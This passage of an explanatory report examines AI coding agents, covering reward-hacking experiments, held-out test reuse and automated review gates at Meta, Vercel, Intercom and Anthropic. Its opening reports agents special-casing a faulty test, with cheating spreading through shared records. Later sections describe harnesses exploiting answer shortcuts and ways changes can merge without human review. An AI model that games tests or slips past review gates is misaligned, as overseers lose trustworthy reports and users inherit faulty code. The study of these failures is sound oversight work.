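*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing test inputs and told agents to say so if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated. Most sessions used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the figures below are for that model unless otherwise noted.

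Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid attributes the difference to one sentence, which told teams that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

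Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This contrast overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams in which someone had already cheated were probably working on problems that made cheating easy. Another experiment avoided this problem by planting the record, and one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. With gpt-4.1, the planted cheat raised the rate to 86%, compared with 9% without it, and with gpt-5.6-terra to 58%, compared with 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat.

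| What the record or team chat showed | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, plus a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Catching a cheat therefore did not make it harmless. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. It's unclear how many would have cheated anyway, because that experiment had no group with an empty record. In other experiments, the cheating rate with an empty record ranged from almost nothing to 44%. The difference between the two warning rows is easier to interpret. A warning worked well before the system had accepted the cheat and poorly afterwards.

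Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

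Cheating also carried over to new work, though mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. Giving the second problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes narrowed the gap to 39% versus 32%.

These rates come from an unusual situation in which honest work could never pass and Vaid usually supplied the first cheat. Most tests in a real project are correct. But a loop that keeps whatever passes the visible tests still marks gamed changes as accepted, and later agents build on them. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

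### How a held-out test wears out

A hidden test, like the confirmation set described earlier, becomes less reliable each time the agent tries again because of its result. After twenty rounds, the surviving compression program is the one that happened to suit the held-out pictures, even though the agent never saw them.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways a reused test lets through useless changes. The first two, picking the luckiest of several candidates and making many comparisons, are the noise problems from the previous section. The third is specific to reuse, because earlier results influence what the agent proposes next. Later candidates are therefore no longer independent of the test, but ordinary statistical tests assume that they are.

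Their remedy, named REUSE, tells the agent only whether the loop accepted a change and never gives it a score. Everything that the agent can learn about the test is then in the sequence of decisions, and it is possible to count the sequences. With one candidate per round, *p* acceptances before round *t* could have fallen in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different sets of rounds, where C is the number of ways to choose *p* items from *t* − 1. REUSE shares out the permitted chance of any false acceptance, α, so that each comparison gets

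δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*)].

The loop then compares the old and new versions on the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. If the change had no effect, either version would be equally likely to win each of these tasks. REUSE accepts the change only if so many wins would be sufficiently unlikely by chance. Suppose that α is 5% and that δ is split equally between this test and an estimate of the size of the gain. A change then needs at least eight wins in the first round, even with no losses, and at least 36 in round 50 after three acceptances. TDAD scored each version on ten issues, too few to ever produce 36 wins.

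In an experiment with 30 runs of 200 rounds, a small language model tuned a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. The loops reused 2,000 evaluation examples, and Sun and colleagues checked each accepted change on 50,000 others. Keeping the best candidate in each round led to 75 false acceptances, nearly a fifth of the total, while REUSE led to none. The final programs improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 percentage points in accuracy with the first method and 7.02 with REUSE. Reusing the examples had inflated the first figure by only 0.43 points. The false acceptances did little harm to accuracy in this experiment, but in product code somebody would have to maintain each needless change.

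*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found that reusing evaluation data did little damage under ordinary conditions. On eight machine-learning tasks, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. When agents had access to the evaluation data and instructions to maximise the score at all costs, their score on that data was more than 10% better than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. An evaluation seems to become unreliable more slowly when agents get only yes-or-no feedback than when they can read its data.

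Even a held-out test that nobody has consulted can mislead if it shares a flaw with the visible test. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, a study of loops that rewrite an agent's harness, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. Many questions included an option saying that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. In the visible set, that option was right all 21 times it appeared, and three different methods found this pattern. One of the resulting harnesses, built around a very small model, correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its held-out score rose without a comparable gain in mathematical ability.

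Ding and colleagues disabled the shortcuts they could find and measured how far the scores fell. Across 21 settings with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average, and extra computation for another 14%. They found few shortcuts on real software bugs, but two of the four harnesses that one method evolved for those bugs still did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. *Bad Genius* (2026) recommends varying the test procedure as well as the tasks, because a shortcut that depends on the procedure works on every task in the benchmark. SpecBench partly does this, since its held-out tests differ in kind from its visible ones.

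### Keeping the final test outside the loop

The surest way to keep an agent from seeing a test is to create the test after the agent has finished. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) assembled its held-out data, which covers 2017 to 2025, only after the agent's search had ended. The paper notes that an agent with internet access could still have downloaded such data itself, and suggests cutting off that access during the search.

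A software team can rarely wait for new data, so it needs rules about who may use the final test and when. *SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a large loop with such rules. The loop was meant to make Pi, an existing harness for coding agents, use fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The work was partly a response to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that automatically improved harnesses helped little on tasks not used in the search.

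The search began with 152 ideas and used 535 practice environments, most of them built from real GitHub issues. Before the search started, the team set the measures of ability and efficiency and decided how much ability a candidate could lose. The agent could not change these rules. A candidate had to stay within the limit on every ability measure and improve at least one efficiency measure. The team then tested finished candidates on EdgeBench, a separate benchmark with 51 public tasks, using 11 tasks to accept or reject candidates and reserving 40 for the last evaluation. If a candidate failed, the team dropped it and sent nothing back to the loop, so the agent could not patch it to suit the test.

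Four changes survived, and together they form SoL-Pi. With the model used in the search, they cut token use on EdgeBench by 49% and cost by a third. The average score fell from 44.8 to 42.0, which Liu and colleagues call comparable. With Claude Opus 5, which was not used in the search, the cost also fell by a third, and the score fell about as much as it had with the first model. On 63 tasks from another benchmark, SoL-Pi solved 15 and the original Pi solved 18. The saving therefore looks real, but the changes also seem to make Pi slightly less capable.

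The separation was less complete in the reported results. The EdgeBench averages cover all 51 tasks, including the 11 that had helped to decide which candidates survived. The researchers also present a "Performance" version, which contains only the change that scored highest on EdgeBench for each model. With the search model, the score rose to 47.2. With Opus 5, a different change scored highest, and the score rose to 50.5. Both changes beat the original Pi with both models, so some of the gain may be real. But the researchers selected these changes by their EdgeBench scores, so the size of the gain can only be measured on tasks that had no part in the selection.

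## How automated gates decide which changes need a person

A change that makes the compression program faster on new pictures in a held-out test could also send customers' pictures to the wrong server, and the test wouldn't catch that unless somebody had thought to check for it. Teams have traditionally relied on a second person to notice such problems. An automated gate decides which changes can go ahead without that person's review.

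### Two changes on their way through RADAR

Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, Meta's gate for low-risk changes, in enough detail to follow two imaginary changes through it. The first deletes a function that no other code seems to call. It comes from a *runbook*, a prepared prompt that the RACER tool uses to do one type of task. The second is a login change that keeps customers logged in for 30 days instead of one. A coding agent made the one-line edit at an engineer's request, and the engineer submitted it under their own name.

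RADAR first classifies a change by who or what wrote it. The login change would probably count as human-authored, although an agent generated the code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that AI assistance blurs this category. How RADAR treats the deletion depends on the kind of software that made it. If a fixed script had made it, Meta would have vetted the script once and then landed its diffs without a risk score or AI review. The output of a script that calls a language model can vary from file to file, so RADAR checks each of its diffs separately. RADAR runs the same checks on each diff from a runbook, and the runbook must also have a good track record.

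That record covers the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and landed enough diffs to be judged on. People therefore have to review a new runbook's changes until it has built that record. Meta also keeps a list of runbooks that it never lets through because they caused an incident or touch sensitive areas. It excludes any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name, so that automation doesn't change tests without a person seeing it.

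A runbook with a clean record can still be faulty. If Meta required 300 landed diffs (Adams and colleagues don't give the number) and one in 100 of a runbook's diffs caused an incident, the runbook would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. RADAR limits the damage by capping each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day. This faulty runbook would cause an incident about every ten days at the lowest cap and about 20 incidents a day at the highest.

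RADAR then applies fixed rules, which need no judgement from a model. It sends a diff to a person if the diff touches open-source code, code that already requires extra reviews, or code that falls under financial-reporting law. To pass, a diff written by a person must also be finished, must not contain certain phrases or touch certain files, and must come from an author with a suitable role and a team that handles alerts. If the blocked files include the login code, the login change goes to a person at this step.

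Otherwise it gets a *risk score*, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR expresses the limit as a percentile. At P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores qualify. At P20, the lowest 20% qualify, and at P50, the lowest 50%.

| Source of the change | Usual risk limit | Language model reviews each diff | Other conditions |
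|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | None | No | Approval of the script |
| Script that calls a language model | P20 | Yes | Approval of its configuration |
| Runbook on Meta's approved list | P50 | Yes | 60-day record, daily cap |
| Other runbook | P20 | Yes | 60-day record, daily cap |
| Person | P5 | Yes | Author's role and on-call team |

It makes sense that people face the strictest limit, because a runbook does one narrow job many times and its past diffs are a fair guide to the next one, whereas an engineer's next diff could do anything. The limits also differ between parts of the company. Adams and colleagues describe one organisation, "OrgA", as relaxing the limit for bots so far that the score hardly matters and the AI reviewer decides. Elsewhere they give P50 and P20 as the limits for the same organisation, so it's unclear how much the score affects decisions there.

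The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the changed lines. It sorts each edit into safe types, such as dead-code removal, formatting, added logging or added tests, and looks for risk signals, such as logic errors, large structural changes or ways to bypass a login. It can accept a diff only if it finds no risk signal and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The model generates this rating itself, so an 8 is not a measured 80% chance of being right. The rating's usefulness depends on how well past ratings matched what happened after changes landed.

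The deletion fits a safe type, but the login change alters behaviour, and Adams and colleagues describe the rule for such diffs in two ways. In one passage, every edit must belong to a safe type, which would send the login change to a person. In another, the reviewer may also accept a functional change it judges correct and low-risk, so a confident model could approve a month-long login.

After the last automatic checks, RADAR waits for a set time before landing a bot's diff, so that a person can still reject it. The wait only helps if someone looks at the diff, but RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 diffs in a day, and a busy engineer has little reason to open one that is about to land anyway. A person's diff can get one of two levels of approval. The lower level lets the author land the diff at once and get a human review afterwards, while the higher level has stricter criteria and removes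 the later review. Authors can always choose to wait for a colleague's review. A diff that fails any stage goes to a person. RADAR landed 331,720 of the 535,290 diffs it reviewed, or 62%.

The deletion would probably be among them, and it could still do harm. Some programs assemble a function's name while they run, for instance to pick the right tax report for a country. A search then finds no caller, and the tests may never run that report. The risk score is low because deleting unused code rarely causes trouble, and the AI reviewer classifies the edit as a safe type. All the layers would pass the diff for much the same reason, so five layers don't give five times the protection of one.

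### Passing a risky change and holding a safe one

A gate can err by passing a change that causes an incident or by holding a harmless one for a person to review unnecessarily. A stricter threshold lets through fewer risky changes but holds more safe ones.

Adams and colleagues give an example threshold at which the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 20 of 10,000 diffs would cause an incident. The gate then holds 1,000 diffs, 12 of them dangerous, and passes the other 8 dangerous ones. People read about 83 diffs for each dangerous one, and they still have to spot the fault.

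Now suppose that the gate holds half of all diffs, as a P50 limit does, and that this catches 6 of the remaining 8. (The 6 is an assumption.) People have to read 4,000 more diffs, or about 670 for each extra dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Holding a change pays off if

*p* × *r* × *C* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the change would cause an incident, *r* is the chance that a reader notices the fault, *C* is the cost of the incident and *c* is the cost of the review. Say that a review takes 15 minutes, an incident costs 100 hours of work, and readers notice one fault in four. Reviewing a diff from the riskiest tenth then saves 18 minutes on average, slightly more than it costs. Reviewing one of the next 4,000 saves about two.

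For a diff with the same low probability of failure, a 15-minute review is worthwhile if the failure would take up more than about 670 hours, which a fault in the login or payment code easily could. RADAR's score mainly predicts how likely an incident is, so a team needs another way to account for its severity. A fixed list of sensitive areas is a crude but reliable way to do this.

A percentile limit can also hide a shift in overall risk. A P50 limit passes the lower-risk half of code changes, however risky that half is. If agents begin to write worse code everywhere and the company recalculates the ranking, the gate still passes half of the changes. Meta moved one limit from P25 to P50 during the rollout, and the evidence on whether this was safe comes from revert and incident rates, not from the risk score.

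### How Vercel, Intercom and the Claude Code team draw the line

Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a much simpler gate for the repository that holds its website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, describe a classifier built on Google's Gemini model that labels each pull request HIGH or LOW risk. A person must approve HIGH changes, which cover authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. An agent approves LOW changes, which cover styling, tests, documentation, restructured code and features that are still switched off.

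Two rules override the classifier. A pull request is always HIGH if it changes 100 or more files or any path for which the repository names a required reviewer. The login change would therefore go to a person either because the classifier recognised it as authentication or because somebody had already named a required reviewer for the login files. The deletion would merge without review unless it changed 100 or more files.

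Only the two overrides guarantee a human review. Otherwise, review depends on whether the classifier identifies the risk correctly. It labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, so about one security change in twelve is labelled LOW and can merge unread if no override applies. Some of those are no doubt harmless. The classifier rarely holds changes needlessly, labelling only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes HIGH.

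Phamous and colleagues say they tuned the classifier to prefer a false HIGH to a false LOW. The model has to quote lines from the change before it gives a label, so that the label is based on the code rather than a reassuring title. But it defaults to LOW if it finds no evidence of risk, so a danger it doesn't recognise leads to an approval. This default works against the preference for false HIGHs, and a more cautious design would have a third label for "can't tell".

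The team introduced the gate in steps. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions. Engineers could then see the labels and mark wrong ones, and the agent began approving pull requests only after that. Engineers have since requested changes on 0.9% of LOW pull requests. This low rate may overstate their agreement with the classifier, because people reviewed only 43% of those pull requests, and 70% of those reviews contained no comment.

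Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a gate that puts more effort into reviewing changes and less into sorting them by topic. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, splits the review among separate agents. One judges how well the author described the problem, another compares the change with that description, and others check safety, logic and the company's coding practices. The agents also trace the effects of a change into files it doesn't touch. In a trial on old pull requests, the reviewer objected to a one-line wording change. The engineers thought the objection was a mistake until they found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

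The reviewer does not approve large changes and prompts the author to split them. Small changes are easier to read and undo, but an engineer could split a new login system into eight pieces that each look harmless and might be dangerous together. Any engineer can request a human review, but Intercom lists no areas that always need one. Both the deletion and the one-line login change could merge without a second person if the sub-reviewers found nothing wrong. The gate is fairly strict in practice, since the reviewer evaluates about 60% of Intercom's pull requests and fully approves 19%. It therefore turns down or leaves to people roughly two out of three that it evaluates.

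The Claude Code team separates finding bugs from deciding how many people must review a change. When one of its bug-hunting agents reports a problem, other agents vote on whether it is real, and an open finding blocks the merge. The classifier then sets the number of human approvers, from none to two, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to some paths always need a person. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the process, these include billing, the program that updates customers' copies and the files that configure the automated tests. The list makes sense given the harm that mistakes in these areas could do. A broken updater, for example, could prevent the team from delivering the repair.

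Wang says the team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author". That person can therefore be an engineer checking work they requested themselves. This is the case that made the figures on unreviewed changes so hard to compare.

| Gate | Possible decisions | What always goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Land, or send to a person | Open-source and financial-reporting code, blocked runbooks and files |
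| Vercel | LOW or HIGH risk | 100 or more files, paths with a required reviewer, anything labelled HIGH |
| Intercom | Approve or not | Any change for which an engineer asks |
| Claude Code | No, one or two approvers | Billing, updater and test-configuration files |

A classifier can fail by crashing or by giving a wrong answer, and gates handle only the crash well. If Vercel's model returns nothing usable, the pull request goes through ordinary human review. Phamous and colleagues call this "fail-open", though that term normally means a gate that lets everything through when it breaks. Intercom's account describes no such fallback. A confident wrong answer triggers no fallback, so the team has to find it later from engineers' complaints, reverts or incidents. Even when the classifier correctly flags a risky change, it only sends the change to a person, who may still approve it. During Vercel's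 trial, a reviewer approved the one change that caused an incident, although it was labelled HIGH.

A classifier also reads text that the author of the change controls, so a hostile author could write that text to influence the result. Vercel therefore never automatically approves changes from authors it has no reason to trust, such as first-time contributors.

### Claude Ship, a gate as a product

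Meta and Vercel built gates for their own use, while Anthropic has sold the components of one since 23 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) presents three tools for GitHub. Code Review looks for bugs in a pull request. PR Steward fixes failed tests, conflicts with newer code and problems that reviewers raise, then posts what it changed and how to undo it. Claude Approvals determines whose approval a change still needs, and can approve the change itself. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in beta.

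When Anthropic launched its code review tool, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* stated that the tool "won't approve PRs — that's still a human call". With Approvals, each customer now decides in a policy file which changes Claude may approve. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, each rule lists some paths and sets how many people must approve a change to them and whether Claude may approve it. A rule can depend on facts, such as the number of changed lines or who opened the pull request, or on a classifier's answer to a question that the team writes. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. The tool reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request that loosens the policy is still checked against the existing version.

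A team could use this to require two people for the login code and nobody for dead-code removal. It would have to be careful, because the documentation lists several ways for a change to merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- The check blocks nothing until the team makes it a required check on GitHub.
- The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that asks for one person may ask for no one new.
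- If a rule asks for no people, a bot's pull request can merge unseen.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's approval can satisfy that requirement.
- A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The last of these is easy to miss, since most people would assume that an approved change had been reviewed. The policy also can't read test results, so the team has to require passing tests separately. Anyone who can merge a policy file into the main branch can turn the tool on, so the policy file should be among the paths that need two people. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, recommends starting in "observe mode", in which the tool posts its decision but approves nothing, much as Vercel's classifier did at first. A team can then count how often the tool would have approved a change that a person rejected.

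### When a similar model wrote the code

With all three tools switched on, Claude can write a change, find its faults, repair them and approve the result. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that, on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly fixes a problem before the change's author returns to the pull request. This saves the author an interruption, but they may never think about the fault or the repair.

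Extra reviewers add less protection when they miss the same bugs. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of serious bugs. If five copies of it missed bugs independently, all five would miss the same bug only 0.2% of the time. But if the model never catches 15% of serious bugs, and its other misses are random, all five copies would miss about 15%, and fifty would do no better. Adding a different model that also misses 30%, but whose misses are unrelated to the first model's, would cut the 15% to about 4.5%.

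Reviewing in a fresh session, as the Claude Code team does, removes one shared source of error, because the reviewing agent hasn't seen the writer's reasoning and can't simply accept it. But the reviewer still has the same training as the writer. Voting removes false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that no agent reported, and voters who share a blind spot may reject a true finding.

There is little evidence on how large these shared blind spots are. When paddo tested models on changes from a real codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one task, while a Gemini model passed them every time. On another task, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction at four different effort settings, which Claude Sonnet never did in 80 runs. On one change, models from every company tested failed. These results are about writing code rather than reviewing it, but a model that keeps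 making the same mistake may well overlook it in someone else's work.

His review logs provide more direct evidence. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, they record 51 reviews in which a model from another company checked a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of these reviews, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found at least one serious bug. These bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

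The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews, so these figures don't show that Claude misses serious bugs in 29 of 51 changes. Programmers had added commits between some of the reviews, so a few bugs were new. Claude had also worked at a medium effort setting. Most importantly, nobody compared these results with a second review by Claude itself. Any second review finds something, so measuring independence requires comparing a second review by the same model with one by a different model. paddo fairly calls the figures "a signal, not a benchmark", but they still make a strong case against treating one clean AI review as sufficient.

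Other figures for AI reviewers measure something narrower than the share of bugs they catch. After Anthropic began using Code Review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show how many faults the tool misses. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, but each program contained the same known kind of fault in a short piece of code. A reviewer of real changes doesn't know what kind of fault to expect, or whether there is one.

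The Claude Code team turns past incidents into test cases for its reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score rises, paddo reports. This is an improvement loop in which the reviewer is the program being improved, so with only a few dozen incidents a better score can easily be luck. Because the cases come from faults that somebody noticed, the team can use them to check whether the reviewer now catches the kinds of fault it used to miss, but not to discover other kinds it misses that have not yet caused an incident.

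The team also had to limit the rounds of review and repair between its agents after one pull request went through more than 50 overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. More rounds don't necessarily make a change safer, because each repair is new code that can contain a new bug.

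## What revert and incident rates show about skipping human review

Companies that let software approve changes usually judge the result by the share of merged changes that engineers later revert and the number of production incidents (recorded failures of the live service). The four companies whose gates the previous section described all report good figures, but each uses a different comparison group, and none chose at random which changes would skip human review.

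| Source | Changes with the good result | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, Meta | 535,290 diffs that RADAR assessed, of which it landed 331,720 | All other diffs | One third of the revert rate, one fiftieth of the incident rate |
| Phamous and colleagues, Vercel | 671 low-risk pull requests merged without review | 513 low-risk pull requests that people reviewed | 0 reverts against 2 (0.39%) |
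| Intercom | AI-written changes | Human-written changes | Revert rates of 0.53% against 5.39% on the backend, 0.22% against 2.00% on the frontend |
| Wang, Claude Code | Changes merged in September 2026 | Changes merged in June 2026 | Reverted share down by more than 40%, while merges more than doubled |

### Meta's gate picks the safe changes

RADAR selects low-risk changes to land, so those changes should cause fewer incidents than the rest even if human review achieves nothing. In the earlier example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 of 10,000 changes are dangerous, the flagged group has an incident rate of 1.2% (12 of 1,000) and the rest have a rate of 0.09% (8 of 9,000), about 7% of the flagged group's rate. The sorting alone produces this gap, which would exist whether people reviewed both groups equally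 carefully or reviewed neither.

RADAR's limits are stricter than the one in this example. Even so, a P50 limit could produce a ratio of one to fifty by itself only if the safer half of all changes contained just 2% of those that cause incidents. That would be hard to achieve with a risk score alone, but RADAR also excludes sensitive files and favours edits such as dead-code removal. The difference between Meta's two ratios also fits this explanation, because the score mainly predicts incidents and the gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts.

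Meta's figures don't measure the failure rate of unreviewed changes, because Meta divides by all the diffs that RADAR assessed, not only those it landed. The other 203,570 diffs went to people, who presumably landed some and abandoned others, and an abandoned diff can't cause an incident. If people had abandoned all of them, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high, or about 54% of the revert rate and one thirty-first of the incident rate of other changes. If people landed many of them, the figures mix changes that skipped human review with changes that had it.

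A footnote gives more direct evidence of what human review would have achieved. Experts at Meta examined every incident from RADAR's changes and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Their judgment carries some weight because hindsight usually makes faults look easier to spot. But the experts worked for the company that built the gate, and without the number of incidents, it's hard to know whether they examined three or fifty.

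Adams and colleagues also conclude that Meta raised one risk limit from P25 to P50 "without degrading safety". Their evidence is the same ratios, one third and one fiftieth, which they calculated over all 535,290 diffs rather than by comparing the periods before and after Meta raised the limit. A better test would have compared incident rates in the two periods for changes between P25 and P50, which needed a human reviewer before the limit was raised and could land without one afterwards. Meta could also compare changes just below a limit with changes just above it, which carry nearly the same risk but go to different reviewers. The paper acknowledges that its comparison is "not a causal estimate".

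### How much zero out of 671 can show

Vercel has a better comparison group, because its classifier had labelled every change in both groups LOW. Its result still rests on two reverts. When none of *n* changes fails, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an uncertain proportion, is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

For 671 changes this gives 3.84 / 674.84, or about 0.6%. Seeing no reverts is therefore compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%, which includes the reviewed group's rate of 0.39%. If the unreviewed changes had the same rate as the reviewed group, there would be no reverts in 671 changes about 7% of the time, since (1 − 0.0039)^671 ≈ 0.07.

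The reviewed group's revert rate is uncertain, since two reverts in 513 changes are consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 1.4%. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall among the 513 reviewed changes 19% of the time. If skipping review doubled the risk of a revert, this would still happen about 8% of the time. Phamous and colleagues write that skipping review "made no measurable difference", which is accurate, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a doubling.

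The engineers also chose which low-risk changes got a review. They may have asked for one when a change worried them. If so, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, and the comparison makes skipping review look safer than it is. Some teams asked for reviews because they like to share knowledge, which would have little effect on the risk. The totals don't show how many reviews were requested for each reason.

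Vercel's figures do show how much sorting changes by risk matters. Before the experiment, when every change needed human approval, engineers reverted 1.7% of all changes. During the experiment, they reverted 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people still reviewed. People approved the changes in both cases, so most of this fourfold difference probably comes from which changes the classifier labeled low-risk. Meta reports a similarly large difference in reverts for RADAR.

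Vercel also set stopping rules in advance, which few companies seem to do. The experiment would end if the overall revert rate passed 5.1%, if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week or if the team turned against it. These rules would catch only a severe failure. If 58% of changes skip review, the figure in the post's title, and nothing else changes, the revert rate among them would have to rise from about 0.4% to over 6% to trigger the first rule. A separate 1% threshold for the unreviewed changes was much tighter, and the upper limit of 0.6% meets it.

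Vercel's rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. Vercel handles a little over 400 pull requests a week, so the 1,184 low-risk changes amount to perhaps three or four weeks of work. Over that period, the fall means about three fewer rollbacks, which is well within ordinary variation. Such a short period also leaves little time for faults in the last changes to appear.

### Intercom compares authors, and Claude Code compares months

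Intercom reports the most striking ratio, about ten to one, for both its backend (the code on its servers) and its frontend (the code that customers see). But the ratio compares changes that AI wrote with changes that people wrote, while the post describes the result as one about AI-written code "reviewed and approved through our automated pipeline", which is a different group. Agents are behind 93% of Intercom's pull requests, and the automated reviewer fully approves 19%. Even if all those approvals went to agents' changes, people would have approved about four out of five agent changes. The 0.53% rate may therefore reflect agents' code that passed human review more than code that skipped it.

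The human-written changes are also unusual. When agents do 93% of the work, engineers probably keep the jobs they don't trust an agent with, such as emergency repairs and delicate changes to old systems. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, makes a similar point about approvals in its report *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. If the automated reviewer takes the easy changes, human reviewers are left with the hard ones, and their revert rate rises although they are no worse at reviewing. A fairer test for Intercom would compare the revert rate of all its changes before and after it adopted agents and automatic approval. With the backend rates and the present mix, that overall rate would now be about 0.9%.

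Intercom tested automated approval directly in a pilot where the reviewer approved just over 100 pull requests, and engineers reverted none of them. If the true revert rate were 2%, the same as for human-written frontend code, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no reverts in 100 changes. Over four weeks, Intercom then shipped 497 changes written by Claude to production with only automated approval, but the post gives no separate revert count for them.

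Intercom adds that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused outages in the past. This had to be true while people approved every change, so it shows that reviewers miss faults but not how many they catch. Downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% over nine months in which deployments doubled. But downtime depends on how long each failure lasts as well as how many there are, so faster rollbacks alone could have produced the whole improvement.

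The Claude Code figures compare the same team in June and September 2026. The models, the reviewing agents and the kinds of work could all have changed in that time, along with the rules on human approval. Wang describes several layers of checks that work together, so the fall in the reverted share can't be attributed to any one of them. The share would also fall if agents split the same work into twice as many pull requests, because the same number of faults would be divided by a larger total. Some September reverts may not have happened yet, since changes from June had been in use for about four months when the post appeared on 15 October, and those from late September for about two weeks.

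The number of faults can also rise while the reverted share falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Both changes were larger than that, so the number of reverts may have gone up or down.

### More merges, with people still approving them

Honeycomb doesn't approve any changes automatically, so its experience shows the effect of volume separately from the effect of skipping review. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, mostly because engineers began to delegate more work to agents. Incidents also rose over that period.

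| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 |

Honeycomb's merges rose to about 2.5 times their old level, and the company concludes that incidents grow roughly in proportion to the number of changes. This fits the whole period well enough, but it doesn't explain the second quarter, when incidents rose by two thirds, from 32 to 53. Honeycomb says merges were about level that quarter after allowing for unusual weeks. If the underlying incident rate had stayed the same, a split that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Faults from the earlier surge may have surfaced late, or engineers may have delegated harder work. Honeycomb says none of the failures was spectacular, and credits flags, staged releases and barriers between components for keeping them small.

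If a company adopts an automated gate and merges three times as many changes, its incident rate per change has to fall by two thirds to keep the number of incidents level. Meta, Vercel and Intercom report reverts as a share of changes, which is the right measure of a gate, but customers are affected by the total number of incidents.

### What reverts miss

A revert is only one way to deal with a fault. Suppose an agent's repair to the invoice page puts the wrong year on some January invoices. An engineer who notices may revert the change, correct the line in a new commit (called fixing forward), or switch off the feature's flag. Only the first counts toward the revert rate. Agents make fixing forward easier, so a team that uses agents more could see its revert rate fall while its fault rate stays the same.

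Figures on bug fixes capture some of this, but they are also ambiguous. Jellyfish, which analysed engineering data with OpenAI, found that 9.5% of pull requests were linked to bug reports at the highest level of AI adoption, compared with 7.5% at the baseline. According to Jellyfish, AI may have been causing more bugs, or teams may have been using it to clear old ones.

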